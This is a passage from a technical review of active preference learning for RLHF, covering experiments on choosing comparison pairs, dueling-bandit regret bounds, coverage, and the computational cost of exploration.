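The main weakness of the experiment is that the Gemini-based rater also graded the results. The win rate therefore measures how well the policy learned to satisfy that rater, including any preferences that people don't share. Unlike people, the rater also followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Asghari and colleagues chose a rater much larger than the policy so that its preferences would be complex, but no people judged the final replies. The paper includes a mathematics question that the offline policy answers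 wrongly and the information-directed policy answers correctly, but a single chosen example is weak evidence.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such a win rate can be. Small language models trained with a weak AI rater often won more than 90% of comparisons according to that rater, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Stronger raters caused less damage. The Gemini-based rater is strong, so such a collapse is less likely, but a separate grader would have been a better check.

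Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, with a million comparisons as effective as a billion offline ones. They assume that the policy's rate of losing to the original model falls as a power of the number of comparisons, and fit a separate curve to each procedure. They had 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extrapolates the offline curve to about 5,000 times as much data.

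Small errors in the fitted curves would change the projection greatly. For the gain to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000-fold at a million, the exponent for information-directed exploration has to be about 2.2 times the offline one. If it were 1.5 times as large, the gain at a million comparisons would be about 70-fold. That would still be very large, but the experiment can't distinguish a 70-fold gain from a 1,000-fold one at that scale.

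### Why other experiments find smaller gains

The best answer pairs for training a reward model may not be the best for training a policy directly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models and used different rules to choose which two an AI judge would compare. The researchers used each resulting dataset to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences of less than 0.008 for the fine-tuned model or 0.02 for the reward model are within the experiment's noise.

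| Rule | Pair it chooses | Gain for the fine-tuned model | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair whose winner is most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | One answer from a large model and one from a small model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

InfoMax, which resembles the variance rule, was no better than random choice for the reward model, within the noise, and clearly worse for the fine-tuned model. DPO trains the policy to imitate the preferred answer and avoid the other, so it benefits from pairs with a clear difference in quality. A pair with an uncertain winner may consist of two similar answers. DeltaUCB looks for large gaps in quality, and 5,000 to 10,000 of its pairs produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random ones. The reduction was smaller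 for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 DeltaUCB pairs to match its scores from training on the original dataset.

These results seem to contradict Zhao and Jun's argument that near-ties are the most informative pairs. But Zhao and Jun want to predict the winner of every pair, whereas DPO needs good and bad examples. Asghari and colleagues used both kinds of pair. They asked the rater about uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then trained the policy partly on the replies with the highest and lowest predicted scores.

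DeltaQwen's result is a reason for caution about large-gap pairs. DeltaQwen assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so it needs no judge, yet it produced the best fine-tuned model. The improvement in this test therefore came largely from the contrast between good and bad answers, and much less from learning a particular rater's preferences. If two users wanted different amounts of detail, we couldn't tell from the size of the model that wrote each answer which user would prefer it. DeltaQwen's advantage also disappeared when Melikidze and colleagues used two other training methods.

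Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from active learning in online DPO. They used models with up to 7 billion parameters and several AI raters, including models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Their rule first selects the prompts to which the model's replies are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. Each round of questions and training took about 20 times as long with this rule as with random choice.

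This is evidence against one rule, not against mutual information. The rule doesn't measure disagreement between competing predictions of the rater's choice. A model can be unpredictable because a prompt has many good answers, even if the learner already knows what the rater likes. Large-gap pairs may also have helped less here than they did for Melikidze and colleagues because all the replies came from one model, while theirs came from 30 models of very different quality.

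Active choice did make training more stable in one case. Oh and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless, using a rater specialised in safety. With random choice, the model's benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points between runs because only some runs collapsed. With active choice, average accuracy hardly changed. The benefit was much smaller for the other models they tested on this task.

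*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes a learner that picks a reply that is probably the best, then a second reply to compare it with. The second can be another strong reply or the one that makes the outcome of the comparison most uncertain, and a setting controls the balance between these two criteria. The gain was modest in a test with a tiny model of 70 million parameters and a simulated rater. After 1,400 comparisons, the learner with an equal balance predicted preferences correctly 59.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% when pairs were chosen at random.

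With 3,500 comparisons, accuracy was 63.5% when choosing strong rivals, 58.7% when choosing uncertain ones and 54.9% with random pairs. This was a single run, and accuracy with random pairs was lower than with 1,400 comparisons, so chance may explain part of the difference. Cercola and colleagues also note that in the original RLHF experiments of 2017, choosing comparisons by disagreement within an ensemble made performance worse on some tasks.

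Active choice has a clearer advantage when many possible questions are obviously wasteful. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) uses comparisons to find the best language model for each kind of prompt. If two of ten models are plausible candidates for coding questions, only one of the 45 possible pairs compares them directly, so most randomly chosen questions would be about other pairs. In simulations and on three datasets for evaluating language models, the paper's method needed significantly fewer comparisons than uniform random choice. The method still selects pairs at random, but it gives more uncertain pairs a higher probability. It also includes a correction for departures from the Bradley–Terry model.

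### Tests with real people

Most studies with real people have been smaller ones on personalisation and robotics. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), a learner asked each participant to make a few comparisons, then picked one of 20 answers to a question about food or one of 40 images. Participants compared its choice with the model's default output. In 120 sessions per setting, the researchers found that the improvements seen with simulated users carried over to real ones. In some sessions, participants played an assigned character and expressed that character's tastes instead of their own.

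Questions can be informative without being tiring. *CRED* (2026) tested a method that designs the environments in which people compare a robot's possible movements. Participants answered six questions per task and found the method's questions easier and less mentally demanding than those from alternative methods. The researchers told participants what the robot should value. This let the researchers check what the robot had learned, but the study did not show how people would cope with preferences they had not yet thought through.

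In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), people guided a search for a good trade-off between several objectives by setting desired and absolute limits on each. By the second round of feedback, they had reached better trade-offs than people who compared pairs or ranked whole lists, although the statistical evidence was borderline. But they also rated the mental effort higher, at 3.75 on average compared with 2.25 for ranking. A learner that counts only the number of questions would not account for this extra effort.

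The most direct comparison of active and random questions using real people's answers found no benefit from active questions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several learners on robot-control and maze tasks. In the main experiments, a simulated rater always preferred the movement with the higher true reward. When the paper's own method chose questions on which its predictions disagreed, it matched or beat the other learners on most of the 12 tasks, but it performed so poorly on two that its overall results looked worse than those of its random version. The researchers then repeated the test with comparisons crowd workers had made for an earlier project. None of the learners did better with active questions than with random ones, and none predicted the workers' choices well.

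The paper's method assumes a single rater, but the crowd labels came from many people. If half of them prefer a fast movement and half a careful one, collecting more answers about the same pair will not resolve the disagreement. An algorithm that treats this disagreement as uncertainty that more answers could reduce will keep selecting pairs for which further answers add very little information.

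## How many answers are needed

An experiment shows how many comparisons one learner needed on one dataset. Theorists study dueling bandits to find out how that number grows when options become more varied or harder to tell apart. In these problems, a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine.) The results depend heavily on what the theorists count against the learner.

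### Regret, answers and questions

Average regret counts the shortfall of both options that the learner shows, while weak regret counts only the shortfall of the better one. For three options with hidden scores of 2, 1 and 0, the measures compare as follows:

| Pair shown | Average regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best and best | 0 | 0 |
| Best and middle | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best and worst | 1 | 0 |
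| Middle and worst | 1.5 | 1 |

Average regret suits a chatbot whose users have to read both replies, and weak regret suits one whose users take the better reply and ignore the other. Average regret is zero only when the best option is compared with itself, which teaches the learner nothing, so every useful comparison adds regret. Under weak regret, the learner can keep testing other options against the best one without adding regret. Busa-Fekete and colleagues define both measures with win probabilities instead of hidden scores, so the regret per round is at most one half.

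A developer who pays for each answer may care less about poor replies along the way than about when to stop collecting answers. The relevant measure is then how many comparisons the learner needs to identify an option within a chosen margin of the best, with a probability of, say, 95%. This number is large when the differences between options are small. By Hoeffding's inequality, which many of these algorithms use, it takes about 740 comparisons of a pair to estimate how often one option beats the other to within 5 percentage points, and about 18,400 to estimate it to within 1 point.

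A learner that finds the best option quickly can also keep its regret low. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe algorithms that search until the chance of picking the wrong option is below 1/T, where T is the total number of rounds, and then use the winner for all the remaining rounds. If each round adds at most 1 point of regret, a wrong pick adds at most T points, so the risk of a wrong pick adds at most 1/T × T = 1 point to the expected regret. This works only if T is known in advance.

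A chatbot can also answer most of its users without asking them to compare anything. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) describe a learner that asks for a comparison only when its uncertainty about the gap between two replies' scores exceeds a threshold. They assume that the hidden score is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the best reply to every prompt scores at least Δ higher than any worse reply. The regret is then of order d²/Δ, and the number of questions is of order d²/Δ², however many users arrive. With 10 features and Δ = 0.1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner asks 10,000 questions whether it has a million users or a billion.

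The learner needs to know Δ, and replies in ordinary language rarely have such a clear gap, because changing one word may change the score only slightly. With Δ = 0.001, the number of questions rises from 10,000 to 100 million. The regret also includes only the first reply in each pair, although the method picks the second at random from all possible replies. The theorem does not cover a practical version for language models, which used about half of a dataset's stored labels and scored slightly higher on benchmarks than a version trained on all of them.

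### Regret that grows as a square root

Many results state that regret grows as √T. The learner then keeps losing value, but more and more slowly. The table leaves out constants and compares this with growth as T^(2/3), a slower kind of learning:

| Rounds | Total regret, √T | Average per round | Total regret, T^(2/3) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 22 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 464 | 0.046 |
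| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

Halving the average regret per round takes four times as many rounds if total regret over T rounds grows as √T, and eight times as many if it grows as T^(2/3). A learner that never improves has regret proportional to T.

The square root arises because small differences are hard to detect. If one option is better than another by Δ, the learner needs roughly 1/Δ² comparisons to identify the better one. Each comparison loses about Δ, so the total loss is about 1/Δ, which is small when the gap is large. The loss is also small when the gap is tiny, because a learner that never detects it loses at most Δ × T over T rounds. The worst case lies in between, at Δ = 1/√T, where both amounts equal √T. Over 10,000 rounds, the worst gap is about 0.01, and the learner loses about 100 points.

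A regret limit also gives an estimate of how many answers a learner needs to find a near-best option. If the total regret over T rounds with d features is d√T, a pair picked at random from the learner's history has an expected average regret of d/√T. With 10 features, reducing this to 0.1 points takes about (10/0.1)² = 10,000 rounds.

### The factor κ

The constant κ, the reciprocal of the logistic curve's smallest slope, reflects how little the learner can gain from a near-certain answer. If scores lie between −S and S, the largest possible gap is 2S, and κ grows roughly as e^(2S):

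| Range of scores | Largest gap | κ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 9.5 |
| −2 to 2 | 4 | 57 |
| −3 to 3 | 6 | 405 |
| −5 to 5 | 10 | 22,028 |

Ben Yahmed and colleagues report that several earlier algorithms for linear scores had regret limits of order κ·d·√T. The proofs allowed for every comparison being as uninformative as the worst one. With S = 5, each round adds at most 10 points of regret, so a limit is useful only if it is below 10T. For d = 10, again without constants and logarithms, κ·d·√T falls below 10T only after about 485 million rounds. Ji and colleagues' count of questions also depends on κ. They treat the smallest slope as a constant, but their threshold is proportional to it, and the number of questions grows with the inverse square of the threshold.

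Changing the definition of regret can avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues, whose exploration bonus depends on which differences past comparisons have covered, measure regret by win probability instead of hidden score. A gap of 5 points then adds 0.493 to regret and a gap of 10 adds 0.49995, so the learner hardly needs to distinguish them. This definition is reasonable if the developers want replies that win comparisons, but not if they need to know how much better one reply is than another.

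### The argument that comparisons are as efficient as scores

Ben Yahmed and colleagues keep the regret in hidden scores and still remove κ from the part of the limit that grows with T. They conclude that learning from comparisons is statistically as efficient as observing rewards directly. Their argument has three premises:

1. Every option has a fixed hidden score between −S and S.
2. People choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.
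3. The true scores belong to the class of functions that the learner considers, such as weighted sums of d known features.

A good learner gradually stops showing poor options. Once both options in a pair are close to the best, the gap between them is small, and the slope of the logistic curve is close to its maximum of 0.25. Lopsided comparisons are therefore a problem mainly at the start. After that, the relevant factor is 1/0.25 = 4 rather than κ.

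At this slope, n comparisons estimate a gap with a standard error of 2/√n. The learner would get the same standard error by reading the scores directly, with a random error of 1 point per reading, and dividing n readings equally between the two options. In that sense, a comparison between two close options is as informative as a direct reading. But the claim is about how regret grows, and a precise instrument would still be more informative than a person's choice. With a random error of 0.1 points on the same scale, the instrument would need only a hundredth as many readings to reach the same standard error.

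The argument works only if the learner does move towards good options and does not stop testing rivals too soon. Ben Yahmed and colleagues' algorithm, GINOP, keeps a set of plausible models, meaning all the score functions that fit the past answers nearly as well as the best-fitting one. In each round, it picks the pair with the largest

estimated score of the first + estimated score of the second + uncertainty about their gap

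The uncertainty about a pair is the difference between the largest and smallest gaps that plausible models give it. Suppose options A, B and C have estimated scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.0, and the uncertainty is 0.5 for A and B, 2.5 for A and C, and 2.4 for B and C. Adding each pair's scores to its uncertainty gives totals of 4.3 for A and B, 5.5 for A and C, and 5.2 for B and C, so the learner compares A with C. If more answers leave the estimates unchanged but reduce the uncertainty about A and C to 0.4, that pair's total drops to 3.4 and the learner compares A with B next. Pairing A with itself involves no uncertainty, so that total stays at 4.0. The learner therefore stops testing B once the uncertainty about A and B falls below 0.2.

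This rule ensures that the average regret of a round never exceeds the uncertainty about the pair, as long as the true scores are among the plausible models. For example, if the average regret is 2 points, the plausible models must disagree by at least 2 points about the pair's gap.

For linear scores, the resulting limit on regret is of order

2d√T + κd³

The first term matches the best growth any learner can guarantee, of order d√T. For other classes of function, a measure called the eluder dimension largely replaces d. It is roughly the length of the longest series of questions in which a learner that has fitted all the previous answers can still predict each new one wrongly.

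The second term still contains κ. With d = 10 and S = 5, it is about 22 million points, and the first term stays smaller until about 1.2 trillion rounds. The whole limit drops below 10T after about 2.2 million rounds, compared with 485 million for the older one, but a developer with 200,000 comparisons still gets no guarantee. If scores lie between −1 and 1, the second term is about 9,500 points, and the first term exceeds it after about 230,000 rounds.

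These are upper limits, so a learner may do much better in practice. In simulations with 2,000 rounds and 30 options, GINOP had lower regret than most of the competing algorithms and about the same as one that also avoids κ. The simulated raters answered according to the Bradley–Terry model, so the second premise was true by design.

GINOP chooses from a fixed set of options, but a chatbot receives a different prompt each time. In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) allow for prompts and also remove κ from the leading term. Their learner first picks the option with the highest estimated score, then a rival that combines a high estimated score with uncertainty about the gap between the two. Their analysis shows that the rival's quality matters even if users see only the first option, because a poor rival makes the comparison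 lopsided and the learner gains little information about the first option. The remaining term is larger than GINOP's because it contains κ². With d = 10 and scores from −5 to 5, it exceeds a trillion points.

### When there are no true scores

The first premise fails if preferences form cycles or change over time. How fast the learner can learn then depends on how it defines "best". Saha and colleagues allow preferences to change arbitrarily and aim for the Borda winner, the option with the highest average win rate. With K options and T rounds, their algorithm's regret grows as K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

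The proof uses an example with equal numbers of strong and weak options, such as five of each. One strong option beats weak ones 92% of the time, and the other strong options beat them 90% of the time. Any two strong options are evenly matched, as are any two weak ones. To identify the best option, the learner therefore has to keep comparing strong options with weak ones, and each such comparison has an average regret of about 0.2.

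If the advantage is ε instead of 2 points, finding the best option takes about K/ε² of these high-loss comparisons. Settling for the wrong strong option loses about ε × T. The two losses are equal when ε is about (K/T)^(1/3), and each is then about K^(1/3)·T^(2/3). With 10 options and a million rounds, that is about 21,500, compared with about 3,200 for √(KT).

This trap could not exist under the Bradley–Terry model. If one strong option beat the weak ones 92% of the time and the other strong options did so 90% of the time, the first would have a higher hidden score and would beat the other strong options 56% of the time. The learner could find it by comparing strong options with each other, and would lose almost nothing by doing so.

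The preferences in the example never change, so changing preferences do not explain the slower rate. The absence of hidden scores is not enough to explain it either. In *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gaillard (2022) measure regret by how often a single fixed option would have beaten the ones the learner showed. Regret measured this way grows only as √(KT), even if preferences change arbitrarily. Their method runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, and each picks one of the two options and treats a win as its reward. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives the limit as 4√(KT) + 1, or about 12,650 for 10 options and a million rounds.

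Hidden scores still have a major advantage when there are many options, because a learner that knows the relevant features can estimate the score of a reply that nobody has rated. Without a model of the scores, the learner has to try each option separately, and the limit depends on K, the number of options. A chatbot has far more possible replies than rounds, so K exceeds T. √(KT) is then larger than T, and the limit guarantees nothing.

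### When the choice model or the score model is wrong

Some departures from the logistic curve do little harm. Suppose that people pick at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model. The learner then estimates a true gap of 0.5 as 0.45 and a true gap of 5 as 2.8. The order of the options is unchanged, so the learner can still find the best one. The efficiency argument mainly requires a curve that is steep near a tie. The probit curve is also steep there, so the argument may extend to it, but Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave other choice models for future work.

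The problem is worse if people cannot notice small differences at all. If they choose at random whenever the gap is below half a point, the curve is flat near a tie, where the argument requires comparisons to be most informative. A learner that compares only close rivals could then settle on an option almost half a point below the best and lose that amount in every round. To find its mistake, it would have to compare both rivals with a third option that is clearly different from them.

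The third premise fails if the score depends on something the learner's features leave out. If the features include a reply's length and subject but not its tone, the learner may confidently choose replies that are 0.1 points worse than the best. Over a million rounds, the loss adds up to 100,000 points, while the leading term of GINOP's limit, 2d√T, is 20,000 for 10 features. More answers don't fix the mistake, because none of the functions available to the learner matches the true scores.

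A richer class, such as a large neural network, is more likely to contain the true scores, but it also allows many more ways to fit the same answers. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) note in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* that the eluder dimension can be large for rich classes. A guarantee that looks strong for a reward model with 10 features may therefore be of little use to a developer considering a network that fits people's choices better.

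### How optimism can fail

GINOP is one of a family of optimistic methods, which treat uncertain options as if they were as good as the evidence allows. When a learner can observe rewards directly, trying an untested option that seems promising corrects any excess optimism about it, because a poor result lowers its estimate. A comparison, however, reduces only the uncertainty about the gap between the two options shown, and the learner may be optimistic about a different gap.

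Li and Yan show how badly this can fail in an example with three replies and no prompts. One reply is good, with a hidden score of 1, and the other two are poor, with a score of 0. They analyse an existing algorithm, VPO, which draws both replies in each comparison from its current policy. Comparisons do not fix a zero point for the scores, so VPO measures its optimism relative to a baseline, a fixed mixture of replies. In the example, the baseline is mostly the good reply.

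1. In the first round, the policy gives each reply a probability of one third. With a probability of 4/9, both draws are poor replies.
2. The comparison tells the learner something about the gap between the poor replies but nothing about the good one.
3. The learner looks for the scores that promise the largest improvement over the baseline. It therefore gives the untested good reply the lowest possible score, and at least one poor reply the highest.
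4. The new policy follows these scores and almost never produces the good reply, so the next comparison is probably between poor replies again.

How long this lasts depends on the highest score the learner allows, r_max, and on β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. Until the learner draws the good reply, that reply's probability is at most 1/(2 + e^(r_max/β)). With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 1 in 22,000. Li and Yan prove that the policy has at least a 16% chance of falling short of the best one by at least half a point for e^(r_max/β)/2 rounds, or about 11,000 here. They cite β values of about 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT. Even with β = 0.02, the period would be about 2.6 × 10²¹ rounds.

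The example assumes that the learner recalculates the best policy exactly after every answer. A practical system changes its policy in small steps, so it might well draw the good reply before that reply's probability became so low. But the example still shows that adding optimism to RLHF is not enough to guarantee useful comparisons.

Li and Yan show that an obvious remedy, drawing one reply from the current policy and the other from a fixed reference policy, can also fail. In their second example, the reference policy nearly always gives a terrible reply with a score of 0, while two much better replies have scores of r_max and r_max − 2. If r_max is 10, the terrible reply beats the best one about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second-best about once in 3,000. The learner would need thousands of comparisons against the terrible reply to tell the two good replies apart. In direct comparisons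 between them, the better one would win 88% of the time.

Li and Yan fix this by letting the baseline change. In each round, the learner compares a reply from its previous policy with one from its current policy, and measures its optimism relative to the current policy. If the current policy mostly gives the two poor replies, the untested good reply offers the largest possible improvement, so the next policy favours it. The learner then compares the good reply with a poor one, and the good reply wins 73% of the time.

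With this method, regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is √T when β = 0 and T^(2/3) when β = 1. Regret depends only polynomially on other quantities, including the number of replies and r_max, so no exponential factor remains. Li and Yan conjecture that regret must grow somewhat faster than √T if the exponential factor is removed.

The proof covers only bandits without prompts, where the learner repeatedly chooses from the same finite list of replies. The limit also grows at least as fast as the square of the list's length. A language model has a different and practically endless list for each prompt, so the theorem supports pairing successive policies, but developers can't use it to work out how many comparisons they need.

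Optimism may also be unnecessary when a strong penalty keeps the policy close to a varied reference policy. Wang and colleagues study a greedy learner, which trusts its current score estimates and adds no bonus for uncertainty. It compares a reply from its current policy with one from the reference policy. The random variation in these replies provides the exploration. With prompts, and with scores between 0 and 1, the regret grows only as a power of log T, multiplied by

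(1/β) × e^(2/β)

This factor is about 7.4 for β = 1 but nearly 5 billion for β = 0.1. The regret also compares the learner with the best policy under the same penalty, not with always giving the best reply, so a strong penalty sets a lower target. In a small simulation with numerical rewards instead of comparisons, the greedy learner had lower regret than an optimistic one when the penalty was strong or moderate, and higher regret when it was weak.

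### Coverage and the limits of stored answers

A learner with a fixed dataset cannot ask new questions to fill gaps in its knowledge. Coverage is the extent to which the stored comparisons include the kinds of reply a new policy would produce.

Suppose 1% of the replies in a dataset contain a worked example, and developers want to know how much people value one. In 10,000 randomly paired comparisons, only about 198 pairs include exactly one reply with a worked example. If these pairs are otherwise evenly matched, the estimated benefit has a standard error of about 0.14 points. If only one reply in 10,000 contains one, about two pairs are useful, and the standard error rises to 1.4 points. A policy trained on this estimate might use worked examples in every reply, or never, largely by chance.

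An inequality in Wang and colleagues' proof makes the idea more precise. If no reply is more than C times as likely under the new policy as under the policy that produced the data, then

average squared error on the new policy's replies ≤ C × average squared error on the old policy's replies

The error usually falls in proportion to the number of comparisons, so a policy with C = 100 may need 100 times as many stored answers for the same guarantee. If the new policy gives a kind of reply that the old one never produced, C is infinite, and collecting more of the same data does not help.

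The inequality also partly explains why RLHF uses a penalty. For scores between 0 and 1, two policies trained with the same penalty and reference policy can differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β) in the probability they give any reply. With β = 1, C is at most 7.4, so the error cannot increase much when the policy changes. With β = 0.1, C could be as large as 485 million. A weaker penalty lets the policy improve more, but also lets it move to replies about which the stored answers provide almost no evidence.

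A dataset can also contain many good replies and still teach the learner little about which is best if developers always paired them with much worse ones.

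## What the learner has to compute

A method is statistically efficient if it needs few answers, and computationally efficient if a computer can carry out its steps in a reasonable time. Most limits on regret concern only the number of answers. GINOP picks the pair with the highest total of estimated scores and uncertainty. This is easy with the 30 options in its simulations, because a computer can check all 435 pairs of different options. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible replies of 100 tokens, which is too many for any computer to score one by one.

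A search can be fast even when there are a huge number of options. Navigation software, for example, finds the shortest route across a city almost instantly. A route's length is the sum of the lengths of its streets, so when the software finds a shorter way to reach a junction, it can discard the longer way and every route that continues from it. This shortcut may not work for replies, because a reply's score need not be a sum of scores for its parts. The word "not" near the end can reverse the meaning of everything before it.

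### Counting calls to an oracle

Theorists often assume that a subroutine, called an oracle, can quickly solve the hard part of such searches, and then count how often the learner calls it. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) defines an algorithm as oracle-efficient if it is correct and fast when it has access to the oracle. This separates the logic of a method from problems that neural networks often solve well in practice, though nobody can prove they always will.

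Assuming a strong enough oracle can hide the entire difficulty of the learning problem, so Rohatgi and Foster look for the weakest oracle that suffices. They study a learner that explores a world with endlessly varied observations but few underlying situations, such as a robot whose camera never records the same image twice in a building with ten rooms. A weak oracle learns to predict a number from one image, such as the chance of finding a charger nearby. A stronger one uses two images, for example to predict the chance that the robot moved left between them.

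If the robot has to start every attempt from the entrance, the two-image oracle is necessary and sufficient, under a mild technical condition. If it can return to any situation it has already seen, the one-image oracle is enough. A real robot can rarely do this, but a language model can restart from any point in a half-written reply.

### How the base model limits exploration

For language models, the natural oracle draws a reply from the model. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) separately count how many replies the learner asks someone to score and how many it generates. They assume numerical scores, but say that their algorithm extends readily to comparisons. The weak version of their oracle draws a reply from the base model, the model before preference training. The strong version can also draw from policies of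 the form that DPO relies on, which multiplies the base model's probability of each reply by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here the score is a weighted sum of d features.

The amount of computation depends on how well the base model covers good replies. The coverage factor C is now the largest ratio, over all replies, of the best policy's probability to the base model's. Suppose one reply to a prompt scores 1, all others score 0, and the base model gives the good reply once in 10,000 attempts. With β = 0.05, the best policy gives that reply almost every time, so C is about 10,000.

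Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage always costs computation in the worst case, even with the strong oracle. If scores range over 1 point and there are at least 1/β³ features, an algorithm has to do one of two things. It can ask about at least an eighth of all possible replies, or it can generate a number of replies of at least the order of

the smaller of C and e^(1/(2β))

With β = 0.05, the second quantity is about 22,000, so the learner in the example needs on the order of 10,000 samples. In the proof, one good reply is hidden among many useless ones. Adjusting the policy doesn't help unless the learner already has nearly the right weights, and the number of weight settings to try grows exponentially with the number of features. The learner can instead keep sampling from the base model until the good reply turns up.

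The number of answers, by contrast, need not depend on coverage. Ordinary online DPO may need about C answers, because it gets answers only about replies that its policy happens to produce. XPO, which adds an exploration bonus, needs on the order of d²/ε² answers to come within ε of the best policy, however rare the good replies are. But the bonus creates an optimisation problem that nobody knew how to solve efficiently.

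Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, generates many replies and asks about few:

1. For each prompt, the learner draws many pairs of replies from the base model. It asks about a pair only if the replies differ in a way that earlier questions have not covered well.
2. It fits the scores to all the answers so far.
3. It draws more replies from the base model and accepts each with a probability that rises with its predicted score. It ignores a predicted advantage that rests on features the first step left too uncertain.
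4. It asks about an accepted reply and an ordinary one from the base model, then returns to step 2.

The first step limits the number of questions because each answer makes similar pairs less novel. For example, once the learner has asked enough questions about length, it asks no more about length, no matter how many pairs it draws.

The algorithm's computation grows in proportion to C, as the lower bound requires, but the other factors are large. With 10 features, scores between 0 and 1, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee requires about 10,000 answers and 10^10 × C generated replies, ignoring constants and logarithms. If C is 1,000, that is 10 trillion replies. After training, the policy still works by drawing and rejecting replies from the base model, so it may need roughly C draws each time a user asks something.

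Building the exploration into the policy's training, as XPO tries to do, would take less computation. Foster and colleagues prove that this can't work in general, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of certain logic problems. A learner that asks only about replies drawn from adjusted policies of the form above can't keep both the number of answers it needs and its computing time low. This result doesn't apply to SpannerSampling, because it filters replies after the model has produced them.

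Exploring token by token gives a more hopeful result. If the best policy at most doubles the probability of each token, C for a 100-token reply can still be as large as 2^100, or about 10^30. A second algorithm depends on the per-token factor of 2 instead, because it can restart from promising partial replies. It requires the best policy to be a token-by-token adjustment of the base model using the available features, which is not guaranteed even if the scores are a weighted sum of those features. Foster and colleagues regard it as a proof of concept.

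### What a weak base model can gain from exploration

If a model gives a good reply once in a million attempts, developers could first train it on demonstrations, since hiring more raters does not solve the problem. If this training made good replies a thousand times more common, C would fall by a factor of about a thousand.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea on real language models. The learner generates a large pool of replies and picks a varied subset to check, using the model's internal activations to judge how different the replies are. Programs, not people, checked the answers to mathematics and coding problems. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the method improved the efficiency of checking by more than 50% on four of the five problem sets, compared with picking from the pool at random. The strongest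 models almost always benefited, but the weakest gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their activations were a poor guide to which differences matter.

The method reduces the number of checks but not the computation, because the learner still has to generate the whole pool. This is worthwhile when checks are expensive. In a test on protein design, the learner chose from 2,048 generated sequences for each length and needed 6.7 checks on average to find a plausible protein, compared with 240.3 for random picks. The checks used another model's predictions instead of laboratory tests, so it is not known how many of these proteins would work. Tuyls and colleagues suggest that the approach would also suit feedback from human experts.

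### Random draws in place of an optimistic search

A robot's learner faces a further difficulty, because it cannot simply pick the two movements it wants to compare. It has to find policies that produce them. Optimistic methods look for the pair of policies whose difference is most uncertain, and this search is intractable even in problems with a short list of situations and actions. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a random draw. In each round, the learner:

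1. fits the weights of the reward to all past comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model;
2. draws random weights around these estimates, with more variation where there is less evidence;
3. runs ordinary reinforcement learning as if the drawn weights were correct;
4. asks for a comparison between a movement from the new policy and one from the previous policy.

Suppose a robot is learning to carry a cup, and past comparisons have mostly been about speed. It estimates the weight of speed as 1.0 ± 0.1 and the weight of smoothness as 0.2 ± 1.0. One draw from these estimates might give smoothness a weight of 1.3, producing a very steady movement, and the next might give it −0.7, producing a jerky one. The robot soon learns from the comparisons whether smoothness matters, so later draws vary less. If the true weight of smoothness is 1.2, about 16% of the early draws will be at least that high.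 The proof requires only a fixed chance that a draw is optimistic enough, so the learner never has to search for the most optimistic possibility.

The regret over T rounds is then of order √(κd³T), where κ is the factor for near-certain answers. Randomisation adds a factor of about √d, or 3.2 with 10 features, compared with optimistic methods that cannot be run in practice. A second version ignores regret during training and guarantees only a good final policy. It centres its draws on zero instead of on the estimates, and needs order κd³/ε² rounds. With 10 features, ε = 0.1 and κ = 57, that is about 5.7 million rounds, so the guarantee is not much help in planning a study with real people.

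Both guarantees also assume a reinforcement learning oracle that reliably returns a nearly optimal policy for any weights. Algorithms with this property exist for some simple classes of problem, but in practice developers use neural-network methods that lack it, and each round requires another training run.

### Updating rarely so that people can answer in batches

The method above stops for an answer in every round. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' improved version collects pairs of movements without asking about them and tracks how much information the pairs would provide. When this has grown by a chosen factor, 1 + c, it selects the most informative pairs, sends them all out at once and updates its estimates. Several people can then work on the batch in parallel. The number of batches is at most

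d/log(1 + c) × log(1 + sT/d)

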